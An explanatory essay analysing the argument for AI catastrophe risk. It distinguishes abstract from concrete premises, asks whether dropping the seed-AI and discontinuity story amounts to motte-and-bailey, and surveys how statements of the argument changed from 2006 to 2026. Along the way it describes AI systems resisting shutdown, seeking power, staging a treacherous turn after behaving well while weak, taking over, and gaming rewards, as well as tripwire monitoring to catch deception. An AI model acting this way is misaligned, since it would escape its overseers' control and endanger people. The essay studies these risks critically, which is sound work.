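# Abstract and concrete premises in arguments for AI risk, and the charge of motte-and-bailey

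## The argument for AI risk and the dispute over its wording

The argument for AI risk is the case for thinking that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction, without anyone intending it. Writers have stated it in many versions, most of them since the early 2000s. The danger they have in mind comes from the AI systems themselves, and they treat the use of AI as a weapon as a separate problem. In its simplest form the argument has four steps:

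1. AI systems will become far more capable than people.
2. They may have goals that nobody intended them to have.
3. For most such goals, more power would help, so the systems would have reason to gain it.
4. People might be unable to stop them.

These four lines do not specify a date or a kind of machine, and "may" and "might" could mean a one-in-fifty chance or near certainty. In the 2000s the argument's main proponents filled these gaps with a fairly detailed story. Parts of that story have since fallen out of use, but the four lines remain. Some critics call this a motte-and-bailey, which means holding a strong claim while defending only a weak one. Defenders reply that the argument never depended on the discarded parts.

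### People and texts

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000 to build a superhuman AI. He then came to fear such a system and turned the institute towards the risks. Clara Collier tells this history in *More Was Possible* (2025), a critical review in the magazine *Asterisk*, and traces MIRI's basic position to blog posts and papers from 2005 to 2008. In a long series of posts in late 2008, Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about how fast AI would improve. MIRI later collected the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

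The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, gave the argument its best-known academic statement in *Superintelligence* (2014). *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares, is the version for general readers. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who oppose the argument, found no standard statement of the case for doom, so in *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom* (2025) they chose to answer this book as the closest thing to one. They also complained that it rests on vague theory and parables.

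Two shorter texts set out the basic structure of the argument. *The Problem* (2025) is an essay by MIRI's staff, and *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk* (2024) is a review by three philosophers, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, who take neither side.

### Capability, goals and power

MIRI defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. Board games show what a large gap in ability looks like, though no board-game program comes near superintelligence. The Go program AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the game and no records of human play, and after three days it was far stronger than any human player. The first step of the argument extends such a gap to everything else people do.

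According to Bales and colleagues, the argument requires systems that are very good at the tasks used to gain power, an ability they suggest calling "supercapability". They note that the word "intelligence" can mislead, because the argument does not require a single quantity of that name, consciousness, or humanlike desires. They also describe two ways AI could gain power without supercapability. Software is easy to copy, so a large population of merely capable systems could prevail by numbers if its members cooperated. Or people might hand power over, as an army might hand control of its drones to AI. The first step of the argument therefore has a stronger and a weaker version, and "far more capable than people" may be a stronger premise than the argument needs.

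An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. This literature uses "goal" in a broad sense. MIRI applies the word to any system that persistently changes the world to bring about a particular long-term outcome. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which has no feelings about winning but makes moves that keep tending towards a win whatever the opponent does.

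Unintended goals can arise in more than one way when developers train a system by reward. In an example that Bales and colleagues retell, developers rewarded a program for scoring points in a boat-racing video game, reasonably assuming that points go with winning. The program steered the boat in circles, collecting points endlessly without winning. The reward was wrong in that case, but a system can also learn an unintended goal when the reward is right. In another experiment, researchers trained a system to gather virtual apples while avoiding monsters, and it learned to pick up shields, which helped. It kept picking up shields when placed in a world without monsters. These harmless failures show that training can produce an unintended goal, but they don't show how often this would happen in a far more capable system, or how bad the resulting goal would be.

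According to the orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom put it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A sufficiently intelligent machine would therefore not necessarily notice that its goal was pointless and adopt a better one. Bostrom's examples include an AI whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Such an AI could still be highly intelligent, because "intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

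The thesis is weaker than it may sound, because it is about which combinations are possible, not which ones developers are likely to produce. Bales and colleagues report an objection by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that human intentions, training material and technical limits will constrain the goals of real systems, so a fact about all possible goals may have little bearing on those systems. The argument needs a further premise about how people build AI to get from "could have any goal" to "may well have a bad one".

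The third step relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals. Bostrom therefore expects many intelligent agents to pursue them. For example, a system whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems has a reason to get money, because it could use the money to rent computers and hire research assistants. It also has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't prove theorems while switched off. It has these reasons even though nobody designed it to value money or survival for their own sake. Some goals are exceptions, such as the goal of doing nothing, which money does little to advance. A system can also have a reason to seek some power without having a reason to take all of it.

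An obvious objection to the argument is that people build these machines, have strong commercial motives to avoid a disaster, and can decline to switch on a dangerous one. Bales and colleagues find this reasonable in principle but doubtful in practice. Bad behaviour may be hard to foresee before release, a system might appear safe during development and act differently afterwards, and competing companies and governments may not wait to find out whether it is safe. MIRI describes the AI that people would have to stop as at least the equal of a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. MIRI concedes that the need to run experiments would slow such a nation down, but still expects it to win any conflict, for the same reason a modern army would beat a medieval one.

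### How the capability might arrive

A second group of terms describes the path from present AI to superintelligence. The oldest idea in the group is what the mathematician I. J. Good called the "intelligence explosion". In 1965, as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Good proposed that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, would then spot further improvements, and would soon leave human intelligence far behind. Participants in the 2008 debate called this "foom", a word that imitates the sound of something taking off.

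Recursive self-improvement drives the intelligence explosion. AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research better. Hanson opened the 2008 debate with the analogy of an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools, keeps the best ones to itself, and repeats the process until it can suddenly expand and dominate most industries.

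A seed AI is one specific kind of machine for doing this. Yudkowsky, who claimed to have invented the term, defined it in a mailing-list message, *Re: seed AI* (1999), as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. Such a program might begin by speeding up one of its own search routines, use the time saved to redesign how it learns, and keep improving itself without its programmers' help.

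A discontinuity is a sudden jump in AI capability, rather than steady growth through intermediate systems. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky predicted a discontinuity "at the point where the AI understands how to do AI theory", that is, when the system can do the work of the researchers who built it.

In the story told in the 2000s, a seed AI improved itself recursively, and this caused a discontinuity, which was the intelligence explosion. But none of these terms implies all the others. A company whose AI systems help its staff develop the next generation has recursive improvement without a seed AI. A new training method could produce a discontinuity even if humans did all the design work. An intelligence explosion need not start abruptly either, as MIRI researcher Max Harms argues in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), a reply to Collier's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.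 His example is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which forecasters extended the existing trend in AI development and still arrived at an intelligence explosion. Someone who says "I still believe in the intelligence explosion" may therefore have kept much of the older story or little of it.

### One premise in two wordings

Compare two sentences.

*Concrete:* A seed AI will rewrite its own program and pass, within weeks, from below human ability to far above it.

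*Abstract:* AI systems will at some point become far more capable than people.

Anyone who accepts the concrete premise has to accept the abstract one, but not the reverse. Suppose the concrete premise turns out to be false, because capable AI comes from training ever larger neural networks and improves from year to year. The abstract premise could still be true. If the argument's proponents then drop the concrete premise and keep the abstract one, have they improved the argument or protected it from refutation?

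Either is possible. An engineer might warn that a bridge will fall because a certain bolt is about to shear, then insist that it will fall anyway after inspectors find the bolt sound. If the engineer had already calculated that the traffic is too heavy for the structure, the bolt was only a guess about where it would fail first, and dropping it improves the warning. But if the bolt was the whole reason for the warning, the engineer no longer has grounds for it. The engineer says the same thing in both cases, so the only way to tell them apart is to find out whether there was such a calculation.

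Collier and Harms disagree about AI in much this way. Collier observes that the technology has changed completely since 2008, from hand-written programs to trained neural networks, while MIRI's conclusions have not changed. Yudkowsky told Collier that the argument does not depend on a fast takeoff, meaning a rapid and sharp rise from subhuman to superhuman ability. Collier disagrees, arguing that without a radical discontinuity people would have time to learn from weaker systems, and it would not follow that doom is certain or that every precaution is certain to fail. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms holds that catastrophe is the most likely outcome even if AI progresses fairly slowly, and notes that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately built their book's scenario around AIs that cannot improve themselves much.

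Both sides accept the abstract sentence but disagree about what follows from it once the concrete one is gone, so wording alone cannot settle the dispute. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists three open questions on which the book's thesis depends: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. Only the concrete sentence came with an answer to the third question, which was "very little, and very fast".

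The difference can greatly affect how far a reader should believe the conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that the concrete premise has a probability of 20 percent, and that there is a further 60 percent chance that AI becomes far more capable than people in some slower way. In the remaining 20 percent it never does, and no catastrophe of this kind occurs. If the seed AI would bring catastrophe nine times in ten, the overall probability of catastrophe depends on how likely it is in the slower cases.

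| Chance of catastrophe if the rise is slower | Overall chance at the outset | Chance after the seed AI is ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 72 percent | 67.5 percent |
| 10 percent | 24 percent | 7.5 percent |

The abstract premise is equally probable in both rows. In the first, the seed AI was a dispensable detail, so learning that it will never exist should hardly change a reader's estimate. In the second, most of the argument depended on the seed AI, so learning this should cut the estimate by more than two thirds.

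A stronger conclusion also needs more support. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 percent if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. Bales and colleagues cite a much lower estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, above 10 percent for an AI catastrophe by 2070, and advise readers to treat the arguments as meant to be plausible rather than conclusive. The bare premise that AI will someday surpass people, and may then have the wrong goals, could be enough to support Carlsmith's estimate but fall far short of supporting MIRI's.

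## What makes one premise more abstract than another

Premise A is more abstract than premise B if B entails A but A does not entail B. B entails A when A is true in every possible situation where B is true. By this test, "some AI will become far more capable than people" is more abstract than "a seed AI will become far more capable than people".

Philosophers of science use almost the same test to compare explanations. In *Explanatory Depth*, Weslake (2010) calls an explanation more abstract if it applies to a wider range of possible situations. For example, an explanation of a gas's pressure that lists the position of every molecule applies to only one arrangement of them, while one that cites the gas's temperature and volume applies to that arrangement and many others. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Michael Strevens's book *Depth* similarly requires that an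 abstraction of a causal model contain only statements that the original model entails.

### What the definition can and cannot compare

In many pairs of premises, neither is more abstract than the other. Popper (1959) gives an example from astronomy in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. "All heavenly bodies in closed orbits move in circles" entails "all planets move in circles" and, because a circle is a special kind of ellipse, also entails "all heavenly bodies in closed orbits move in ellipses". Neither of these last two statements entails the other, so neither is more abstract.

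The same can happen when a writer revises an argument about AI. Suppose the writer predicted in 2008 that a hand-written seed AI would surpass people, and now predicts that a large neural network will. Neither prediction entails the other. The writer has replaced one concrete premise with another, and a critic would be wrong to call this a retreat into abstraction.

The number of details in a sentence is also a poor guide to how abstract it is. Compare "any powerful AI will seek power" with "any powerful AI that learned from rewards will seek power". The first has fewer details but is more concrete by this definition, because it covers more systems and so entails the second. Dropping a detail strengthens a claim about *any* AI, though it weakens a claim about *some* AI. So a critic can't infer from a missing detail alone that the argument's proponents now claim less than they used to.

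The definition also doesn't distinguish good abstractions from bad ones. Anyone can make a premise more abstract by adding an irrelevant alternative, as in "either a seed AI will outrun us or a solar storm will destroy the power grid". Weslake discusses the same trick in physics, where joining Newton's laws to the gas law with an "or" produces a "law" that covers both planets and gases but explains neither any better than before. Weslake proposes counting generality as a merit only where it brings in nothing redundant.

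### Three ways to weaken a premise

Writers have at least three ways of making a premise more abstract, and each one loses something different.

The simplest way to make a premise more abstract is to drop a detail, as when "a seed AI will outrun us" becomes "some AI will outrun us". The new premise is stated just as confidently and in terms that are just as clear. It leaves out only the kind of AI, and a critic can ask what other kinds could outrun us.

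A writer can also weaken the modality, the part of a sentence that expresses how certain or possible something is, by changing "some AI *will* outrun us" to "some AI *may* outrun us". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that AI with general human-level ability "may quickly surpass human intelligence, possibly by a huge margin". The word "may" leaves the probability open, but that could be enough for their argument against an AI race between the United States and China, since even a modest chance of losing control of AI would be a reason for caution.

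Blurring a term is harder to spot. The standard example is the change from "utility maximiser" to "goal-directed system". A utility maximiser always takes the action that best serves one fixed measure of value, given its beliefs about the world. Every such system is goal-directed, so the new term is more abstract. But Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that it is also vague. Grace imagines a series of machines for keeping a room at 68 degrees. The first is a thermostat, a later one controls the windows intelligently, and the last would upgrade the house, buy research and build a mining empire. It isn't obvious where in the series the machines start to have goals in the sense that matters.

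This vagueness affects the argument for AI risk because the danger comes mostly from the far end of the series. A utility maximiser has a reason to control anything that could help it, and for many goals that means almost everything. Grace contrasts it with a machine built from a huge number of fixed reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". Such a machine might tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to do so, let alone seeking power. Companies have good commercial reasons to build systems that are goal-directed in some sense, but Grace doubts that these are reasons to build maximisers.

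Vagueness differs from generality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. "Child" is general because it covers both girls and boys, and more information about a person can settle which is meant. It is also vague because no particular day is the last day of childhood, so more information can't identify one. Similarly, "some AI" is general, and "goal-directed" is vague.

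Experts disagree over the word "goal", so they could agree on everything an AI system did and still disagree about whether a premise about its goals was true. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on risks that include AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values. In the comments, one expert attributed the harm to human values imprinted on the model and denied that the AI had goals of its own. Another was willing to call the behaviour "pursuing a goal" even if the goal did not arise as a person's goals do. A third discussed an AI that had written itself a checklist while carrying out a person's instructions, and counted a subtask on that checklist as the AI's own goal.

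Suppose the familiar premise "powerful AI may pursue unintended goals" replaces the older premise "The first seed AI will maximise a utility function that its programmers wrote down wrongly." This change may involve all three operations.

| Concrete wording | Abstract wording | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| the first seed AI | powerful AI | dropping a detail |
| will | may | weakening the modality |
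| maximise a utility function | pursue goals | blurring a term |
| that its programmers wrote down wrongly | that nobody intended | dropping a detail |

Even if the older premise had been about powerful AI in general, the changes to "may" and "pursue goals" would remain. Xu (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, notes that AI can pursue unintended goals only if it behaves in a coherent, goal-directed way. The verb "pursue" therefore contains a separate premise, which is easy to overlook in such a short sentence.

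### More probable, less informative

An abstract premise is always at least as probable as any concrete premise that entails it. Call the abstract premise A and the concrete one C. A is true in every situation in which C is true, and perhaps in others as well:

P(A) = P(C) + P(A without C), so P(A) ≥ P(C).

For example, suppose AI could surpass people by three routes, and only one of them can happen first. A reader gives a 10 percent chance to a seed AI, 15 percent to AI systems that take over the research inside a company, and 5 percent to a sudden breakthrough in training methods. The chance that one of these happens is 10 + 15 + 5 = 30 percent.

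The reader then learns that a seed AI is impossible. This removes 10 percent of the original cases, and the remaining 90 percent now have to count as the whole. Statisticians call this step renormalising:

(15 + 5) / (100 − 10) = 20 / 90 ≈ 22 percent.

The probability of the concrete premise has fallen from 10 percent to zero, while that of the abstract premise has fallen by only about a quarter. The rest remains only because the reader already gave the other two routes some chance. A reader who had given only the seed AI any chance would have gone from 10 percent to zero on both premises.

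The figures also assume that at most one of the three routes can happen, which is why their chances can be added. If the routes were independent, adding would count some futures twice, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − (0.90 × 0.85 × 0.95), or about 27 percent. The calculation further assumes that the discovery about seed AIs is no evidence for or against the other routes.

A more abstract premise is more probable, but it rules out less. Popper defined the empirical content of a statement as the set of possible observations that would refute it. "All planets move in circles" has more content than "all planets move in ellipses", because a non-circular elliptical orbit would refute only the first. When one statement entails another but not the reverse, the first normally has more content and is less probable. A statement like "it will rain or it won't" is certain but uninformative,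 because no observation could refute it.

The premise "A seed AI will outrun people within weeks of being switched on" has a good deal of content, because it would be false if someone switched on a seed AI and it improved slowly for ten years. "Some AI will outrun people at some time" has very little, because however long people wait without seeing it happen, it could still happen later. Popper assigns zero falsifiability to statements that say only that something exists, without limiting where or when.

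Popper therefore wanted scientists to prefer the less probable theory, because they can test it more severely. People who face a possible danger often have different needs. A homeowner deciding whether to buy fire insurance needs to know how likely a fire is from any cause, so a theory about the toaster is of little use. But that theory is relevant if the homeowner wants to prevent a fire.

### Why detailed stories persuade

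The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that the detailed story is often more convincing than the bare claim, even though the bare claim is always at least as probable. People commit what they called the conjunction fallacy when they judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone.

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example is Linda, a fictional 31-year-old woman who is single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. Most participants ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". This ranking cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

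People made the same error when forecasting real events. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students to estimate the chances of various events in 1983. Some estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and others the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The average estimates were 2.2 percent for the flood and 3.1 percent for the earthquake and flood together. That July they put similar questions to 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group gave a 0.14 percent chance to a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The other group gave a 0.47 percent chance to a Russian invasion of Poland and such a break, more than three times as high, although both events together cannot be more probable than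 the break alone.

Tversky and Kahneman attribute the forecasting errors to the causal link in the story. An invasion would be a good reason to break off relations, and people tend to judge how likely the break would be *if* there were an invasion, without also considering how likely the invasion is. In another experiment that supports this, 58 percent of 115 students thought a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, and so no longer helped to explain the heart attack, the error rate fell to 29 percent.

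In the seed AI story, as in the invasion story, each event supplies a cause for the next, so the story may have persuaded readers more than it should have. Yudkowsky made a similar point about predictions in general in his essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, where he invited readers to count the details their favourite futurist adds.

Critics can't conclude from this that the argument was an illusion, because a story can also make people notice a real possibility. Someone who had forgotten about Californian earthquakes has good reason to raise their estimate of a flood after being reminded of them. The mistake is to rate a flood caused by an earthquake as more likely than all floods combined. Tversky and Kahneman also report an opposite bias, in which people tend to underrate an outcome that could come about in many unlikely ways, compared with an equally probable outcome that requires a chain of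 likely steps. "AI will outrun people somehow" could come true in many ways, so readers who overrated the seed AI scenario may also be underrating the abstract premise that replaced it.

### General and specific arguments for working on AI

Sam Clarke's 2021 forum post *General vs specific arguments for the longtermist importance of shaping AI development* applies a similar distinction to whole arguments. Longtermists hold that improving the far future is a moral priority, and the post is about how to persuade them to work on AI. Clarke gives two example arguments, one near the general end of the scale and one near the specific end. Both start from the premise that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world profoundly, could plausibly arrive this century.

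The next claims in the specific argument are that something like *What Failure Looks Like*, a pair of catastrophe scenarios by Paul Christiano, would then be plausible, and that most of the value of the long-term future would be lost in such a scenario. The next claim in the general argument is that transformative AI would then probably be one of the best opportunities to improve the long-term future. Clarke places Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles* between the two. Ngo argues that AI systems with undesirable goals could take over, but does not claim that they would do so in any particular way.

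Clarke thinks the strongest case for working on AI is fairly general, and regrets that introductions to the subject usually present a more specific one, sometimes even one about a self-improving superintelligence. Critics often point out that experts disagree about which scenarios are plausible. Clarke thinks this disagreement counts against the more specific arguments for working on AI but not the general ones.

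One reply to the post explains that "strongest" here means most likely to be correct. It illustrates the drawback with an analogy. "The climate is messed up" is very likely true but doesn't help anyone decide what to do, whereas "greenhouse gases are warming the Earth" suggests cutting emissions. Clarke largely agrees, and proposes using general arguments to explain why people should care and specific ones to decide what they should do. Another reply objects that someone persuaded by the general argument could end up working on a problem that wasn't part of it.

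Clarke's scale differs slightly from abstraction by entailment. Christiano's scenarios could be plausible even if nobody could do much to prevent them, so the specific argument's premises don't entail that AI is a good opportunity to improve the future. The two arguments also have different conclusions. The general argument could persuade someone who expects no takeover to work on AI, so it gives little support to the claim that a takeover is likely.

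### Abstract premises can be exact

Abstraction and vagueness are independent, so critics can't dismiss a premise as too unclear to assess just because it is abstract. "All planets move in ellipses" is more abstract than "all planets move in circles", but it is just as exact, because an ellipse has a mathematical definition. (Popper calls the statement about circles more "precise", but he means that it allows fewer shapes.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise describes "prime number" as a general term that is not vague, since there are infinitely many primes and no borderline cases.

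The word "goal" is a harder case. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a formal measure that scores a system against a utility function. The score is higher the better we can predict the system's choices by assuming that it is trying to maximise that function. If the goal is to reach some cheese in a maze, a mouse that wanders at random gets the minimum score, and a mouse that always takes the uniquely best turn gets the maximum.

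With such a measure, one could state the premise that some AI system will score above a stated threshold for a utility function its developers did not intend. This premise is very abstract because it leaves open the type of machine, the date and how the goal arose. It is also exact once someone fixes the threshold and lists the functions the developers intended.

The definition can be exact without capturing what people were worried about. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure is objective. They point out that in a maze with no cheese, a mouse looking for cheese behaves no differently from one wandering about. When there is cheese, the same movements might fit the goal of eating that piece, eating any cheese, or no longer being hungry. An AI system's intended goal and an unintended one could differ just as subtly.

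The premise that power is useful for a wide range of goals has also been formalised in decision theory, in Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Tarsney finds some truth in the premise but doubts that it can predict much, because one cannot always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its final goals. The premise is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, is more critical and raises five challenges to the leading attempts to prove that AI would seek power.

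Exact wording can also expose a gap that loose wording hides. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes the claim that power would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will actually pursue power. Writers often run the two together under the name "instrumental convergence". The second claim does not follow from the first, because an agent usually has several goals and may be unwilling to sacrifice the rest for one of them. For example, a student might not steal an exam paper even if doing so would get them better marks.

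## Which premises have lasted since 2008 and which have not

Both sides of the dispute over AI risk assume that writers kept the abstract premises and dropped the concrete ones. One way to check this is to identify which premises prominent statements of the argument from different years depend on.

Seven statements cover the period. The earliest is Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a 2006 draft chapter for a book published in 2008. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* followed in 2014. Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* appeared in 2022, the same year Grace wrote out the basic case. Bales and colleagues published their review in 2024. MIRI made its case in 2025, in the essay *The Problem* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *AI Survival Stories* by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) classifies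 the ways humanity might survive AI.

In the table, "required" means the author's conclusion fails or weakens without the premise. "Mentioned" means the author uses the premise as an example, an option or one support among several. "Absent" means the premise plays no part in the author's stated argument, though the author may discuss it elsewhere.

| Premise | Yudkowsky, 2006 | Bostrom, 2014 | Carlsmith, 2022 | Grace, 2022 | Bales and colleagues, 2024 | MIRI, 2025 | Cappelen and colleagues, 2026 |
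|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed AI | mentioned | mentioned | absent | mentioned | mentioned | mentioned | absent |
| Discontinuity | mentioned | required | absent | mentioned | mentioned | mentioned | absent |
| One dominant AI | mentioned | required | absent | absent | absent | mentioned | absent |
| Hand-specified goals | mentioned | mentioned | absent | absent | mentioned | absent | absent |
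| Utility maximisation | absent | mentioned | absent | mentioned | mentioned | absent | absent |
| Unintended goals | required | required | required | required | required | required | mentioned |
| Power as a means to most goals | mentioned | required | required | mentioned | required | required | mentioned |
| Loss of human control | required | required | required | required | required | required | required |

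The arguments require the abstract premises (unintended goals, power as a means and loss of control) in 17 of 21 cases, and the four concrete premises at the top in only 2 of 28. The abstract premises have therefore held up better, but the concrete ones were not required at the start. Yudkowsky's chapter strictly needs none of them, and both "required" marks belong to Bostrom's book, which came out years later.

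### The passages that decide the marks

Yudkowsky's chapter describes a seed AI that "might increase in intelligence extremely fast". He calls this one of the most critical points about AI, but presents it as a possibility to prepare for. He also describes a path to catastrophe without a sudden jump, in which researchers accumulate algorithms that work, never understand how the combined system functions, and believe without good reason that it will be friendly.

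That description fits present-day AI better than the seed AI story does, since developers train neural networks without understanding much of what goes on inside them. Yudkowsky did not foresee this in any detail. In the same chapter, he compares some early researchers' hopes for neural networks to alchemy. His general worry about builders who don't understand what they have built has held up better than his view of the technology.

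Bostrom gives self-improvement a large role. As Bales and colleagues recount, he expects rapid progress after "crossover", the point at which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. But he also considers other routes to superintelligence, such as copying a human brain in software, so a seed AI is not necessary. Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that plan and act on their plans, however those systems came about. It also counts the power that misaligned systems gain in aggregate, so it does not require any single system to take control.

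The 2025 marks are close judgments. MIRI writes that AI with human-level generality is "likely to quickly result in" superintelligence, which sounds like a discontinuity. But Yudkowsky denies that the argument depends on a fast takeoff, and Harms noted that the AIs in the book's scenario cannot improve themselves much. The scenario follows a single AI, but only as an illustration.

The premise that people specify an AI's goals by hand has faded most clearly. Yudkowsky's proposed remedy in 2006 was "Friendly AI", an AI "created with specified motivations". He divided the possible failures into technical failure, where the program does not work as its programmers think, and philosophical failure, where it works but they specified the wrong thing. Philosophical failure assumes that somebody specifies the goals. Bales and colleagues keep part of this premise, since one of their two routes to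 misalignment is a badly chosen reward. In MIRI's current account, nobody writes an AI's goals, because they emerge from training.

Even the abstract premises are not equally secure. In 2006 Yudkowsky had no general thesis about power, only the example of an AI that uses the atoms in people's bodies for something else. Grace lists the usefulness of power as one of several reasons for expecting bad outcomes. Bales and colleagues point out in a footnote that people might deliberately give an AI the goal of gaining power, in which case the danger would not depend on instrumental convergence. Cappelen and colleagues give an argument with two premises, neither of which mentions goals: AI will become extremely powerful, and it will then destroy humanity.

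### What depended on a sudden jump

Bostrom's two "required" marks follow *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), which Tom Adamczewski wrote at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed. Adamczewski finds three features in *Superintelligence*: a focus on the alignment problem as the source of the danger, the hypothesis of a discontinuous jump in AI capabilities, and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe is likely. An existential catastrophe is one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

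According to Adamczewski, three steps between the alignment problem and the conclusion depend on the discontinuity.

One is what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate the world. An AI with this advantage must be far ahead of every other AI as well as of people. A sudden jump in progress could leave one system without rivals, but if progress is gradual, the leading system will have rivals only slightly weaker than itself, and they could help contain it.

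Another premise is that people cannot solve the alignment problem by trial and error. Engineers usually learn from the failures of early, weak versions of a machine. A jump from harmless systems to an overwhelmingly powerful one would skip the versions whose failures are serious enough to learn from but small enough to survive.

The third is the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win. A gradual rise in AI ability makes this less likely to surprise people, because some systems would try to hide their aims before they were skilled enough to succeed, and people would catch them.

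*Continuity Assumptions* describes two ways developers could use such intermediate systems. They could train a large model and constantly watch its performance on "tripwires", tasks designed to reveal deception or a treacherous turn. If abilities grow smoothly, clumsy attempts should set off the tripwires before skilled ones can avoid them. Developers might also align a system about as capable as themselves and use it to help align its successors. The essay calls this at least hypothetically possible, but a sudden jump in abilities would rule it out.

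Assuming gradual progress instead of a discontinuity weakens these three steps but does not refute the conclusion. People could see a flaw early and still not know how to fix it. A company might keep selling a flawed system because it was useful and seemed aligned enough at its current level of ability. Accidents could get worse for years while governments argued over how to respond. "Gradual" can also mean anything from months to centuries, and people would be much worse placed with two years to learn from weaker systems than with two hundred.

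Adamczewski then turns to arguments that became prominent after the book. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace drop the discontinuity but keep the focus on alignment. They argue that if people spread AI systems through the economy before solving the alignment problem, human values will gradually lose their influence over the future, because the most capable decision-makers will have other values. This argument relies on a gap between AI systems and people, rather than the gap between the best AI and the second best that was crucial to a decisive strategic advantage. Adamczewski notes that Christiano and Grace seem to leave open whether the result would count as an existential catastrophe.

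Other writers went further and dropped the alignment problem. They worried that people would misuse AI, that AI would make war between great powers more likely, or that competition would force people to sacrifice what they valued. None of these dangers crucially depends on a sudden jump. But Adamczewski thinks they are rarely existential in scale, so these writers changed the conclusion as well as the premises.

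His study partly supports the charge of evasion. It documents that a premise the original conclusion depended on fell out of favor, and that writers had made the replacement arguments in less detail than Bostrom made his. But at least one replacement is just as concrete as the original. Christiano replaced a seed AI's sudden takeover with a slow loss of human influence in an economy run by AI systems. Both are specific courses of events, and neither entails the other.

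Adamczewski also found it unclear which argument motivated the people who gave priority to AI. Knowing this would help them choose what to work on. Someone who fears a sudden jump may want a solution to the alignment problem that works the first time, whereas someone who fears a war over AI may think diplomacy is more urgent. People may also regard a sudden jump as the main reason to act even if they give it only a one-in-ten chance.

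### Imprecise premises on both sides

Ben Garfinkel, a research fellow at the same institute, spent much of this period examining the classic arguments and gave his conclusions in a long interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020). He had at first found the arguments convincing, and he still thought AI safety well worth working on. But he thought few sceptics had gone through the arguments point by point, even though a lot of money and many careers now depended on them.

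Garfinkel questioned the concrete premise of a discontinuity, because he saw no clear reason to expect a massive jump in the capabilities of a single system. AI had been taking over human tasks one at a time, with chess in one year and some kinds of image recognition in another. The range of tasks that one system can handle, its independence and the length of its plans could all increase just as gradually. The first AI able to do everything a person can do would then arrive in a world already full of systems that outperform people at most things. By that time, people would have seen small failures and built some institutions to deal with them. Garfinkel compared this to climate change, which people handle badly, but far better than they would if the climate had changed completely overnight.

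He was equally critical of the abstract premises. He found the arguments' concepts, such as "optimisation power", "general intelligence" and "goals", fuzzy, and did not regard their toy thought experiments as strong evidence.

Bales and colleagues later showed how much can depend on one of these words. Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers both assume that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to improve AI. Bales and colleagues write this as an equation:

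C(t) = a × I(t),

where I(t) is the amount of intelligence available at time t, C(t) is the capacity to design intelligent systems, and a is a positive constant. The equation makes sense only if intelligence comes in amounts that one can multiply. Suppose that one can only rank systems, so that system B is smarter than system A, but not by any particular factor. Then "10 percent more intelligent" has no meaning, and neither does the premise. Bales and colleagues do not claim that this is so, only that supporters of the premise have yet to show otherwise.

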